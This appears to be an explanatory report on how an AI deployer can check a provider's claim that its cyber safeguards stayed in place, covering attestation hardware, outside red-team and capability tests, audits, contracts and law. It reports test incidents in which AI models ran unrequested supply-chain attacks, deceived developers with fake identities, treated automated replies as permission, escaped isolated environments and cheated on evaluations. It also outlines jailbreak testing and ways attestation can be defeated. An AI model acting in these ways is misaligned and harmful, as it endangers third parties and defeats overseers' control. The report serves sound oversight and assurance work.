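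Jin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in a set of real chat messages, and that 41% of what it flagged was safe. At that rate, it would miss about 460 of 1,000 unsafe messages, and each of those could still carry a valid report. The test covered toxic content rather than cyberattacks, so it is weak evidence of how well Corvus 2's classifiers work.

If an attestation system requires a public guardrail, users can calculate the expected measurement, but a dishonest developer can study the same code to find ways around it. A provider with a secret classifier could let an auditor confirm the measurement privately. In either case, someone still has to test the safeguard with misuse requests. An audit in an enclave can then tie the test result to the version in use, but a weak test will still give an unreliable result.

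### Weaknesses of trusted hardware

The provider being checked often controls the machine. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by observing side effects such as timing or memory use, and by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time. Others have tampered with memory or physically attacked the hardware. Manufacturers can fix some of these faults and revoke trust in older versions, so a customer's software has to check the version and patch level as well as the signature.

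An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key could produce false reports. Help Net Security notes in its article on the Weight Custody Manifest that a valid signature looks the same whether the hardware or a thief used the key.

The customer also has to trust whoever vouches for the hardware, which is AWS itself for the AWS enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used. If Larkfield were worried that its cloud platform might be cheating, a report signed by the same platform would be weak reassurance. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that customers can choose which report to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the weights or the test questions.

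*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is reliable only if the expected values are up to date. If Larkfield's approved list still contained an old version with a known flaw, the host could run that version and pass every check.

Proofs such as FlashProve don't rely on a chip's secret key, but they depend on correct software. Anthropic's team used a formal proof system to verify the protocol's main security properties and wrote a reference verifier in the same system. The team doesn't promise that its paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match exactly, so people still have to check that they do.

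### What the leading providers offer

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of AWS, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. As of September 2026, none of them offered hardware attestation or zero-knowledge proofs for answers from its model API, although Google and AWS rent out protected machines. Ansari blames the lack of hardware attestation on the companies' product decisions, since the technology is available.

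Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, which lets the service confirm that the reasoning is genuine when a customer sends it back in a later request. An outsider can't use these signatures to verify which model or safeguards produced an answer. AWS, Google and OpenAI provided tools for evaluating models, but none of them signed the results cryptographically.

Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, which uses enclaves to keep customers' prompts from the host. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published papers on the idea. Smaller hosts such as Phala and NEAR AI already use enclaves, though their record is mixed. The gateway OpenRouter disconnected three hosts, apparently including Phala, after researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and found signs of a breach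 or misuse. The disconnection alone doesn't show that Phala's enclaves failed.

FlashProve also makes part of Ansari's assessment out of date. That assessment found working proofs only for small models, and Anthropic has now released code for proofs on a much larger model. However, Anthropic tested the prototype on Meta's model, and the overhead is still far too high for routine use on every request. Private inference could reach customers sooner, but its main purpose is to protect their data. Before relying on it as evidence about cyber safeguards, Larkfield would need to know whether the provider's measurements include the classifiers, their thresholds and Larkfield's account settings.

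## Tests and audits by outside bodies

Government institutes, testing firms and auditors often have access to a model or its maker's records that Larkfield can't get. They produce three main kinds of evidence, and only some of it concerns whether safeguards are still in place.

| Outside evidence | What the outsider does | What it could confirm about Corvus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Gives the model attack tasks, usually with safeguards off | How much damage the model could do if its safeguards failed |
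| Safeguard test | Tries to get prohibited help with the safeguards on | That the safeguards were running on the test date, and how hard they were to get around |
| Procedure audit | Compares the provider's records with its stated rules | That the provider tested and approved its classifier releases as promised during the audit period |

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model's success at a task establishes a lower bound on its abilities. Likewise, a successful jailbreak in a safeguard test proves that a weakness exists, while a failed search shows only that these testers didn't find one in the time they had.

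### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

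The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI did not say whether safeguards were off in this test, though it later said that switching off providers' cyber classifiers is standard in its cyber testing.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the range simulates a research company with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The builders planted no route to the target. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and had to recover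 the stored password hash of the research network's main administrator.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so if the runs were independent, its true success rate on this range is at least about 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

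The safeguards were off for all of these runs. Several other conditions made the attack easier than it might be in a real company. No security staff responded to alarms, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and the goal was narrow. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could improve the models' results.

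GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target in Irregular's tests, but AISI used different targets, so both findings can be right. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on tasks that require evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A real security team might therefore have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded in Zero Energy. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warns that the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

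AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, without the public version's stricter safeguards, according to OpenAI's reply in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Deployers who build on the public version can still use the result to judge how much depends on those safeguards.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In September 2026 AISI published a different kind of test, of whether a model would attack systems outside its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in the simulation, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. To get its code accepted, GPT-6 Astra created fake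 identities, deceived developers and argued against accurate security reviews.

Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

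The cyber classifiers were off, so the test gives some evidence of how well the model's training restrains it without the outer safeguards that OpenAI designed to block such behaviour. A deployer whose product can run code and reach the internet can't rely on that training alone. This behaviour poses less risk to Larkfield, whose assistant only returns comments. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently because of them.

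### Published safeguard tests

AISI also tests safeguards with expert attackers, who usually look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safety rules on many requests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) summarises two years of this work. The testers found some way to bypass every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase.

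Time is a useful measure because it reflects the attacker's effort, which a blocking rate on fixed requests does not. But it also depends on the attacker's experience. Experts who have broken ten systems may break the eleventh faster even if its safeguards are just as strong, while beginners might never succeed. The summary has no separate figure for cyber misuse, and a jailbreak that works for one subject may fail for another because providers often use different classifiers for each.

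The 40-fold rise is good evidence that at least one provider strengthened its protections between generations. It can't show whether the provider later kept them, because it compares two models, each tested around the time of its release. To check this for Corvus 2, AISI would need to record how long its testers took in July, then have equally skilled testers who didn't know the July method attack the same service in October. AISI could also retry the July jailbreak, which would take less work. If the provider had fixed it in July and it worked again in October, the provider would have lost a protection it once had.

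Attack methods also improve while a safeguard stays the same. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If testers used it on Corvus 2 in October and succeeded faster than in July, the new technique could be the reason, even if the provider had changed nothing. Its statement that the safeguards "have not been degraded" could be true while customers had less protection against a skilled attacker. A careful test report would give results for both the old attacks and the new one.

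AISI agreed in May to work with Microsoft on further safeguard testing, and in July it reported early lessons from attacking the monitors that leading AI companies use internally. Often the only public account of such work is a sentence in the provider's own report, so Larkfield should ask whether the testers have published their findings themselves.

### Confidential testing for the US government

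A June 2026 executive order led to voluntary US government testing of advanced models. The government asks developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, according to an opinion column in Semafor. The White House talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating cyber risks, but doesn't plan to publish the details. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt cheaper software.

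Some AI safety advocates object to the secrecy of government testing. They argue that governments don't test medicines or cars in secret, and that outsiders who can't see how the government tests a model have little reason to trust its judgment. The secrecy is also a practical problem for deployers, because a provider could mention government testing in its marketing without anyone outside knowing whether the testers had tested the safeguards at all.

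Secrecy is easiest to justify for offensive techniques. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help attackers, and the government may want an early look at new capabilities for its own defence and operations. Semafor's columnist adds that the government probably has little to hide yet, because the science of testing AI is young. He compares AI testing with aviation in the 1920s, before decades of accidents, research and regulation made flying safe.

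These reasons justify withholding attack methods more than withholding everything. An agency could publish the version tested, the date, whether safeguards were on and a short conclusion without helping an attacker. AISI published the design, run counts and main flaws of Zero Energy. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The US Government Accountability Office has also published covert tests of safeguards on four public services.

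Larkfield can learn little from the fact that its provider took part. If the provider released the Corvus 2 snapshot on 15 June, it would have submitted the model by about 16 May, more than six weeks before the attestation's baseline of 1 July. Even a favourable result couldn't show that the safeguards stayed in place after that baseline. Corvus 1, the weaker fallback model, might not have qualified for testing. Larkfield can still ask whether the government tested Corvus 2 with the production classifiers on, and whether the provider may share the conclusion, though the provider might refuse because of the government's terms.

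### What audits of procedures cover

Most test reports describe how a service behaved over a few days. An audit can cover months, so it is better suited to checking a claim that nothing has changed. But an auditor examines only what is in the audit's scope, which may not include cyber safeguards.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for SOC 2 reports. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls at one date, while a Type II report covers a period, commonly three to twelve months. The security criteria mainly concern intruders who attack the company's systems, so a provider could get a clean report that does not cover customers who use its model to attack someone else.

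ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certification body checks that the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems, chooses controls to address them and reviews the results. A certificate usually lasts three years, with smaller audits each year. The standard sets no minimum blocking rate for cyber requests. The organisation lists its chosen controls in a statement of applicability, so Larkfield could ask whether its provider's statement includes the cyber classifiers.

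The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has written a more specific set of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how auditors should examine a company that develops models. Several of its controls come close to what Larkfield wants to know:

- The provider filters or blocks inputs and outputs as its policies and the law require, and monitors how well this works.
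- The auditor examines safety mechanisms inside the model, such as refusal behaviour.
- The provider documents what changed from the previous version.
- The provider can detect unauthorised configuration changes, and checks its security controls again after an update.
- An independent body assesses the provider at least once a year.

The guidelines' controls on inputs and outputs could cover a provider's cyber classifiers if its policy forbids help with exploits. But an auditor might concentrate instead on prompt injection and other attacks against the model, which the guidelines discuss at greater length. The controls also don't specify how much misuse a provider must block to pass. Under the guidelines, the auditor collects SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO certificates as evidence and confirms that they cover the training environment, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

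| Framework | Period | Does it cover cyber safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Commonly 3 to 12 months in the past | Only if the provider includes them among the controls the auditor tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Usually a three-year certificate with yearly audits | Only as far as the provider's chosen controls and certified scope include them |
| AI Controls Matrix | Independent assessment at least once a year | Input and output filtering and refusals, with no required blocking rate |

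If the provider's SOC 2 report covers January to June 2026, it leaves a gap from Larkfield's baseline of 1 July onward. Companies often cover such gaps with a bridge letter, in which management states that nothing important has changed since the audit, but Larkfield would then be relying on the provider's word again.

Auditors also often test only a sample. Suppose the provider released 12 new versions of its cyber classifier during the period and put one into service without the promised misuse test. An auditor who chose five releases at random would have a 5 in 12 chance, or about 42%, of picking the one that missed the test. With so few releases, Larkfield could reasonably ask the auditor to check them all.

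A useful audit for Larkfield would test a control such as "Every new classifier release stops at least 92% of the misuse test before we use it." The auditor would compare the list of releases on the servers with the dated test results, then look for accounts with unapproved exemptions. This would support the attestation's clauses on changes and account settings. Someone with technical skills would still have to judge whether the misuse test was any good.

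### Evaluators inside the provider

An evaluator who works inside the provider could combine an auditor's access to records with a tester's skills. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The access such evaluators get will decide what they can confirm. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels:

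- With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as its activity or token probabilities.
- With "de facto white-box" access, the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights.
- With white-box access, the evaluator has full access.

Tlaie and Farrell argue that black-box tests miss problems that appear only in certain settings, and that internal reviews suffer from conflicts of interest. They favour deeper access, including comparisons of a model's safety before and after fine-tuning. In 2025 they thought on-site evaluation was the best format but not yet feasible. Providers have reason to be careful, because someone could steal the model's weights through an evaluator's account or computer.

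All four levels describe access to the model, but most of Larkfield's questions are about the systems around it. An embedded evaluator would also need to read the classifier settings, the release history and the list of account exemptions. Even black-box access would be enough to rerun the misuse test each month if the evaluator used the same host and access level as an ordinary customer.

An evaluator working inside the company may be less independent. The provider controls the building, the computers and perhaps the contract, and a confidentiality agreement could stop the evaluator from publishing an unfavourable finding. The pledges alone give Larkfield no evidence about Corvus 2. Larkfield would need both a dated statement from a named evaluator covering its provider's cyber safeguards and the rules on what the evaluator may publish.

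### Faulty test environments

Outside testers make mistakes too, and several became known in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, based on 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

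The incident exposed weaknesses in AISI's test. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. AISI had no real-time monitoring built for the evaluation, and discovered the problem when its general security systems detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The incident does not show that the safeguards on public services failed, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the providers' cyber classifiers.

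A second testing body disclosed similar incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A commentary in SC Media says Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from third-party test environments. OpenAI disclosed that an environment used for tests with Irregular was connected to the internet, although the model had been told it was not. The model attacked a real website whose name happened to match that of a fictional target.

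Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying fault in one test scenario. If two providers cite outside tests that the same evaluator ran in the same environment, one mistake could affect both results. A reader comparing the providers might wrongly count those tests as independent confirmation.

OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face in July by a different route, escaping from an isolated internal environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that delivered packages to it. A configuration check before the test might have caught the fault at Irregular but would have had little chance of finding this flaw.

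Faults in a test can raise or lower a model's score. A prompt that hides the intended solution can make a model look less capable. The router error in Zero Energy made the models' task easier, and open internet access could let a model find an answer instead of working it out. AISI reported in July that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The faults disclosed in the summer mainly concerned the isolation of capability tests, but similar mistakes could make a safeguard test inaccurate. Corvus 2's protections would look weaker than they are for Larkfield if the tester used an account with an exemption, and stronger if the testing software counted failed connections as refusals.

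AISI has promised closer control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. In October it reported on the security changes in place and the work still to do. This openness is a reason to trust AISI more than a tester that reports no faults, because that tester may not have looked for any.

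### Telling customers about a fault found later

An evaluator may discover a fault months after delivering a report. The commentary in SC Media proposes that contracts for AI testing require three things.

First, the evaluator should keep a dated record of every run. The record would include the model, the safeguard settings, the targets, the version of the test environment, its actual network rules, whether other customers shared it, and where the evidence is stored. Second, the evaluator should notify every customer whose runs used a seriously faulty environment, even if the fault was found during another customer's test. Most contracts now require notice only if something went wrong in the customer's own engagement. Third, customers should be able to ask the evaluator to check whether their past runs used the faulty configuration and report the result.

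The proposal requires notices only for serious faults in systems that the customer's tests used, so evaluators wouldn't have to report every small bug. It also doesn't require them to reveal other customers' confidential information. Keeping the records is a harder problem, because companies delete old logs and the people who run a test may not know which version of the environment they used.

Suppose an outside firm tested Corvus 2 in July and reported that the service stopped 940 of 1,000 misuse requests, or 94%. In October, the firm finds that its software counted lost connections as refusals. The firm checks its run records and finds that 300 of the requests never reached the service. The service therefore stopped 640 of the 700 it received, or 91.4%, which is below the 92% floor in Larkfield's attestation. Without the run records, nobody could correct the figure, and the firm would have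 to repeat the test on a service that might have changed since July.

The provider is the evaluator's customer in this case, so a correction notice might never reach Larkfield. Larkfield should ask the provider to pass on corrections to any report the provider has used to support its attestation.

### Questions to ask about an outside report

A report from AISI or a testing firm needs the same details as a provider's own report, including the version tested, the dates, the access level and which safeguards were on. A deployer should also put these questions to the provider or the outside body:

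1. **Has anyone repeated the test?** One result gives a baseline. Evidence that the safeguards are still as strong requires a second result, from the same test and with a similar amount of effort.
2. **How hard did the testers try?** For a safeguard test, the report should state their skills, hours, number of attempts and knowledge of the system.
3. **Which controls did the auditor test?** The deployer should look for cyber classifiers and account exemptions by name, check how many releases the auditor sampled, and read any exceptions in the full report. A certificate or logo doesn't contain these details.
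4. **Who paid, and who decided what to publish?** Payment by the provider is normal and needn't discredit the work, but the evaluator should be free to publish an unfavourable result.
5. **What went wrong during the test?** A good report describes failed runs, configuration errors and signs that the model recognised the test.
6. **Will we hear about a fault discovered later?** The evaluator should be able to say which environment it used for each run, and the provider should agree to forward any correction.

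## Contract terms and legal duties behind the statement

Larkfield can ask its provider for records, test results and corrections, but it can insist on them only if a contract or a law entitles it to them. The wording of the contract also largely determines what Larkfield can recover if the attestation is false.

### What the standard contracts promise

The main part of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of 23 November 2026, contains no promise to keep any safeguard in place and no duty to announce changes to a model. Anthropic supplies its services "as is", with no warranty of their quality. The contract also includes several other documents, among them the Service Specific Terms, so a deployer should check those for promises too.

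OpenAI gives one warranty that might help a deployer. In its May 2025 services agreement, it promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. This covers public documentation and any that OpenAI gives the customer directly. A newer agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. The version approved on 30 April 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, contains the same warranty.

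A customer could argue that a system card or manual page describing cyber classifiers counts as documentation, and that OpenAI therefore breaches the warranty if it provides the service without those classifiers. OpenAI could reply that a system card describes a model at its release, and that it warns customers in its documentation that it is still calibrating the safeguards. OpenAI can also edit its public pages, so the customer would need dated copies.

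| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | AWS, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant warranty | None in the main terms | The services match their documentation | None; the services come "as is" |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for most new contract terms | When an update materially reduces functionality | 12 months before AWS ends a material function the customer uses, with exceptions such as emergencies |
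| Cap on compensation | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Payments for the service concerned in the previous 12 months |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with a few exceptions | Excluded |

These notice duties don't fit a weakened safeguard well. If OpenAI tightened a classifier until it blocked ordinary code reviews, Larkfield could say the service had lost functionality. But few people would call it a reduction if OpenAI loosened the classifier, because the service would then answer more requests.

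Another term in the May 2025 agreement lets a customer leave if OpenAI materially weakens the security features of its services as a whole. The customer has to act within five business days of the change, which the term doesn't require OpenAI to announce. The term is probably more about protecting customers' data than limiting misuse. OpenAI gave federal buyers a better version, in which the five days start when the customer becomes aware of the change. OpenAI also needs the government's consent to materially reduce the services. A buyer with enough purchasing power can therefore get terms that the standard contract lacks.

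Providers already write safeguard duties into contracts, but they place them on customers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, a customer that disabled or ignored relevant safety features loses OpenAI's protection against copyright and similar claims over the model's answers. Under an addendum for federal customers, attached to the agreement that GSA approved, a customer that uses OpenAI's API to generate code must restrict that function to its own staff or monitor outside users for misuse, and a person must review the code before launch. Providers could define similar duties for themselves.

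### How a signed letter becomes binding

Larkfield's attestation came in a letter signed by one officer, and standard terms can make such a letter hard to enforce. AWS's customer agreement replaces all earlier representations on its subject and excludes extra terms from questionnaire responses. Many companies check suppliers with security questionnaires, but under this agreement a reassuring answer wouldn't become a contract term. Anthropic can update its own terms, but any other change requires both parties' signatures.

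In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI rejects any terms in a customer's own purchase order, but the order form agreed by both sides takes priority over the rest of the contract. However, OpenAI's separate service terms state that they prevail over the agreement if the two conflict. A safeguard clause should therefore be in a signed order form or amendment and state that it prevails over all other terms, including later online updates.

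Larkfield buys through a cloud platform, so it also has to work out which company can make each promise. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, another company's model may come with that company's own licence terms. A customer can therefore have one contract with the platform and another with the model's provider. Larkfield needs signed commitments from both, because the platform can promise to send requests to the right model and pass on its labels, but only the provider can promise that it has kept the refusal training or tested a new classifier.

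In many legal systems, a company that relied on a false statement can claim for misrepresentation or fraud, even if the statement was in a letter outside the contract. But the company may have to prove that the signer knew the statement was false or was careless about whether it was true. A warranty is easier to enforce because the provider can breach it by an honest mistake.

### Who pays when a safeguard fails

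Suppose Corvus 2's provider used Anthropic's terms, and Larkfield paid it $15,000 a month. The cyber classifiers stop running, an attacker uses Larkfield's assistant to develop an exploit, and the incident costs Larkfield $2 million. Even if Larkfield proved a breach of contract, it could recover at most $180,000, or 9% of its loss, and nothing for customers who left.

The victim might sue the provider instead. Anthropic requires customers to cover its costs when third parties bring claims over use that violates its usage policy, including use by the customer's own users. The cap does not apply to this duty, so Larkfield could owe the provider more than the most it could recover from the provider.

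Under the same terms, the customer doesn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement. This exception makes a safeguard clause more valuable, because switching off the classifiers might not be a breach unless Anthropic had promised to keep them running. If it had, Larkfield could argue that Anthropic should bear the part of the loss caused by the breach.

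Anthropic also promises to comply with the laws that apply to providing its services. If a provider with this term broke such a law, a customer might have a contract claim, even if only a public authority can enforce the law itself.

### What EU law entitles a deployer to know

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began to apply to new models in August 2025. Article 53 requires the provider of such a model to give documentation to firms that intend to build it into their own AI systems, and to keep that documentation up to date. Larkfield would qualify if it offered its assistant in the EU. The documentation has to give Larkfield a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help it meet its own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

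- the tasks and kinds of system the model is meant for, and its acceptable use policy
- its release date, licence and methods of distribution
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- where applicable, information about the data used to train and test it.

The list doesn't include classifiers, blocking rates or a history of changes to safeguards. Larkfield could reasonably ask which security requests Corvus 2 refuses, because those refusals are a limitation of the model. It would have a weaker basis for demanding the date of every threshold change, because Article 53 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

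Providers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its Transparency chapter, a provider should normally answer a justified request from a firm like Larkfield within 14 days.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. It requires providers to always assess four risks, including cyberattacks. The provider sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. The report must describe the safeguards and their limitations, and the provider must update the report when there is reason to think the case for the model's safety no longer holds.

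This is close to the information Larkfield wants, but the Code does not require providers to give customers the full report. A provider publishes a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive details. The AI Office could therefore know that a classifier had become less effective while Larkfield still held an attestation from July.

Article 89 lets Larkfield file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office if it believes a provider has broken the rules. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose such a fine on a provider that gives misleading information in response to a formal request. A fine might make providers more careful, but it would not compensate Larkfield.

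### State laws on false statements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later and, as amended, closely resembles California's law. Both place most of their duties on developers that make very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
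|---|---|---|
| Required statements | A published framework for managing catastrophic risk, a report with each new or substantially modified model, and reports of critical safety incidents to the state | A published framework, and reports of safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| Prohibited statements | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or a large developer's compliance with its framework | Materially false or misleading statements about similar matters |
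| Enforcement | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Whether California's law covers Larkfield's sentence depends on what the provider has put in its framework. Suppose the framework commits the provider to running cyber classifiers on all general-access traffic. If the provider switched them off and then told Larkfield it was following the framework, the state could treat this as a false statement about compliance.

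If the framework didn't mention these classifiers, the state would have to connect the statement to catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Its provision on cyberattacks covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a person launches using an exploit written by Corvus 2 might therefore fall outside that provision.

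California also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This would probably cover an officer who checked the classifier records but missed a fault that nobody could reasonably have found. Larkfield would still have relied on a false statement, which is another reason to want a warranty. Larkfield can report its suspicions to the Attorney General, but it can't sue for the penalty itself. The law protects certain employees who report violations, so evidence might come from inside the provider.

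Illinois' SB 315 requires an audit, which California's law does not. An audit could compare the provider's safeguard records with its published promises. Before relying on the audit, Larkfield should check when the requirement takes effect, who enforces it, whether the audit covers cyber classifiers, and whether customers may see the report.

### The US government's proposed clause on language models

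GSA has proposed a contract clause that would divide duties among the firms behind an AI service. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the revised text of 17 June 2026 concerns data in large language models, whereas the March draft it replaced covered AI systems generally. According to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026), GSA took comments until 3 August and could adopt the clause through formal rulemaking, a deviation from its existing purchasing rules, or both.

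The clause would apply to GSA contracts under which a language model processes government data. According to PubKGroup, it would exempt incidental uses of a model and models embedded in commercial products. The clause lists four roles: Developer, System Operator, System Integrator and Service Provider. If Larkfield sold its assistant to a federal agency, the company behind Corvus 2 would presumably be the Developer and the cloud platform a System Operator. Larkfield might be the System Integrator, the Service Provider or both, depending on the definitions.

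The contractor would have to pass the relevant duties on to each firm that fills a role. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that these duties could reach firms that aren't party to the main government contract. Larkfield could therefore need the model's developer to accept terms that the developer never negotiated with GSA.

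The main duties concern data and include limits on access, a ban on training models with government data, and notice of incidents within 72 hours. A provider could meet all of these while loosening its cyber classifiers. Private contracts could still copy the division of roles, because each promise comes from the firm that controls the relevant safeguard.

### Software self-attestation as a precedent

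The US government has already tried using signed statements about security. In March 2024 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a form on which software suppliers attested to their development practices. The chief executive or an authorised employee had to sign it. The supplier stated, among other things, that it built the software in secure environments, kept records of where its components came from, and checked the code for vulnerabilities. It also promised to notify the affected agencies if any part of the statement stopped being true.

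In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the memoranda that had required agencies to collect these signed statements, on the grounds that the process was unproven and burdensome and put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies can still ask for the form if they consider it appropriate to the risk. The withdrawal shows how easily a broad duty to sign such statements can come to look like paperwork, though it doesn't prove that the statements are useless.

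Another law can make false security statements expensive. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its loss, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An insider can bring a case on the government's behalf and receive part of the money. Three settlements from 2025 resemble problems that could arise with AI safeguards:

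| Organisation | What the government alleged | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP, a defence contractor | It reported a security score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later calculated −142, and the company took almost a year to correct the record. | $4.6 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | It submitted a score of 98 for a "virtual" environment that did not match any system handling the protected defence data. | $875,000 |
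| Illumina, a maker of genetic sequencing machines | It sold agencies products with security weaknesses while claiming that their software met cybersecurity standards. | $9.8 million |

In the Illumina case, the government argued that the claims were false whether or not a security breach had occurred. A buyer who applies that theory to an attestation doesn't have to wait for an attacker to exploit the weakness. But the case ended in a settlement rather than a court ruling, and none of these cases concerned the CISA form.

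### What carries over to AI models

The three cases closely parallel Larkfield's situation. A provider that reported a 94% blocking rate in July, learned in August that the true figure was 80%, and did nothing until the following summer would resemble MORSECORP, and one that tested a configuration no customer used would resemble Georgia Tech. The CISA form's duty to report changes also suits AI services well, because an attestation is most dangerous when it was true at signing but has since become false.

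Other features are harder to apply to AI safeguards. The form dealt mostly with practices that a supplier either followed or didn't, but a safeguard's performance is a rate that depends on the test. The government could refer to published guidance on secure software development, but no comparable standard sets how many cyber requests a model should stop. A provider can also change its classifiers at any time, while software with a fixed version number usually stays the same until the next release.

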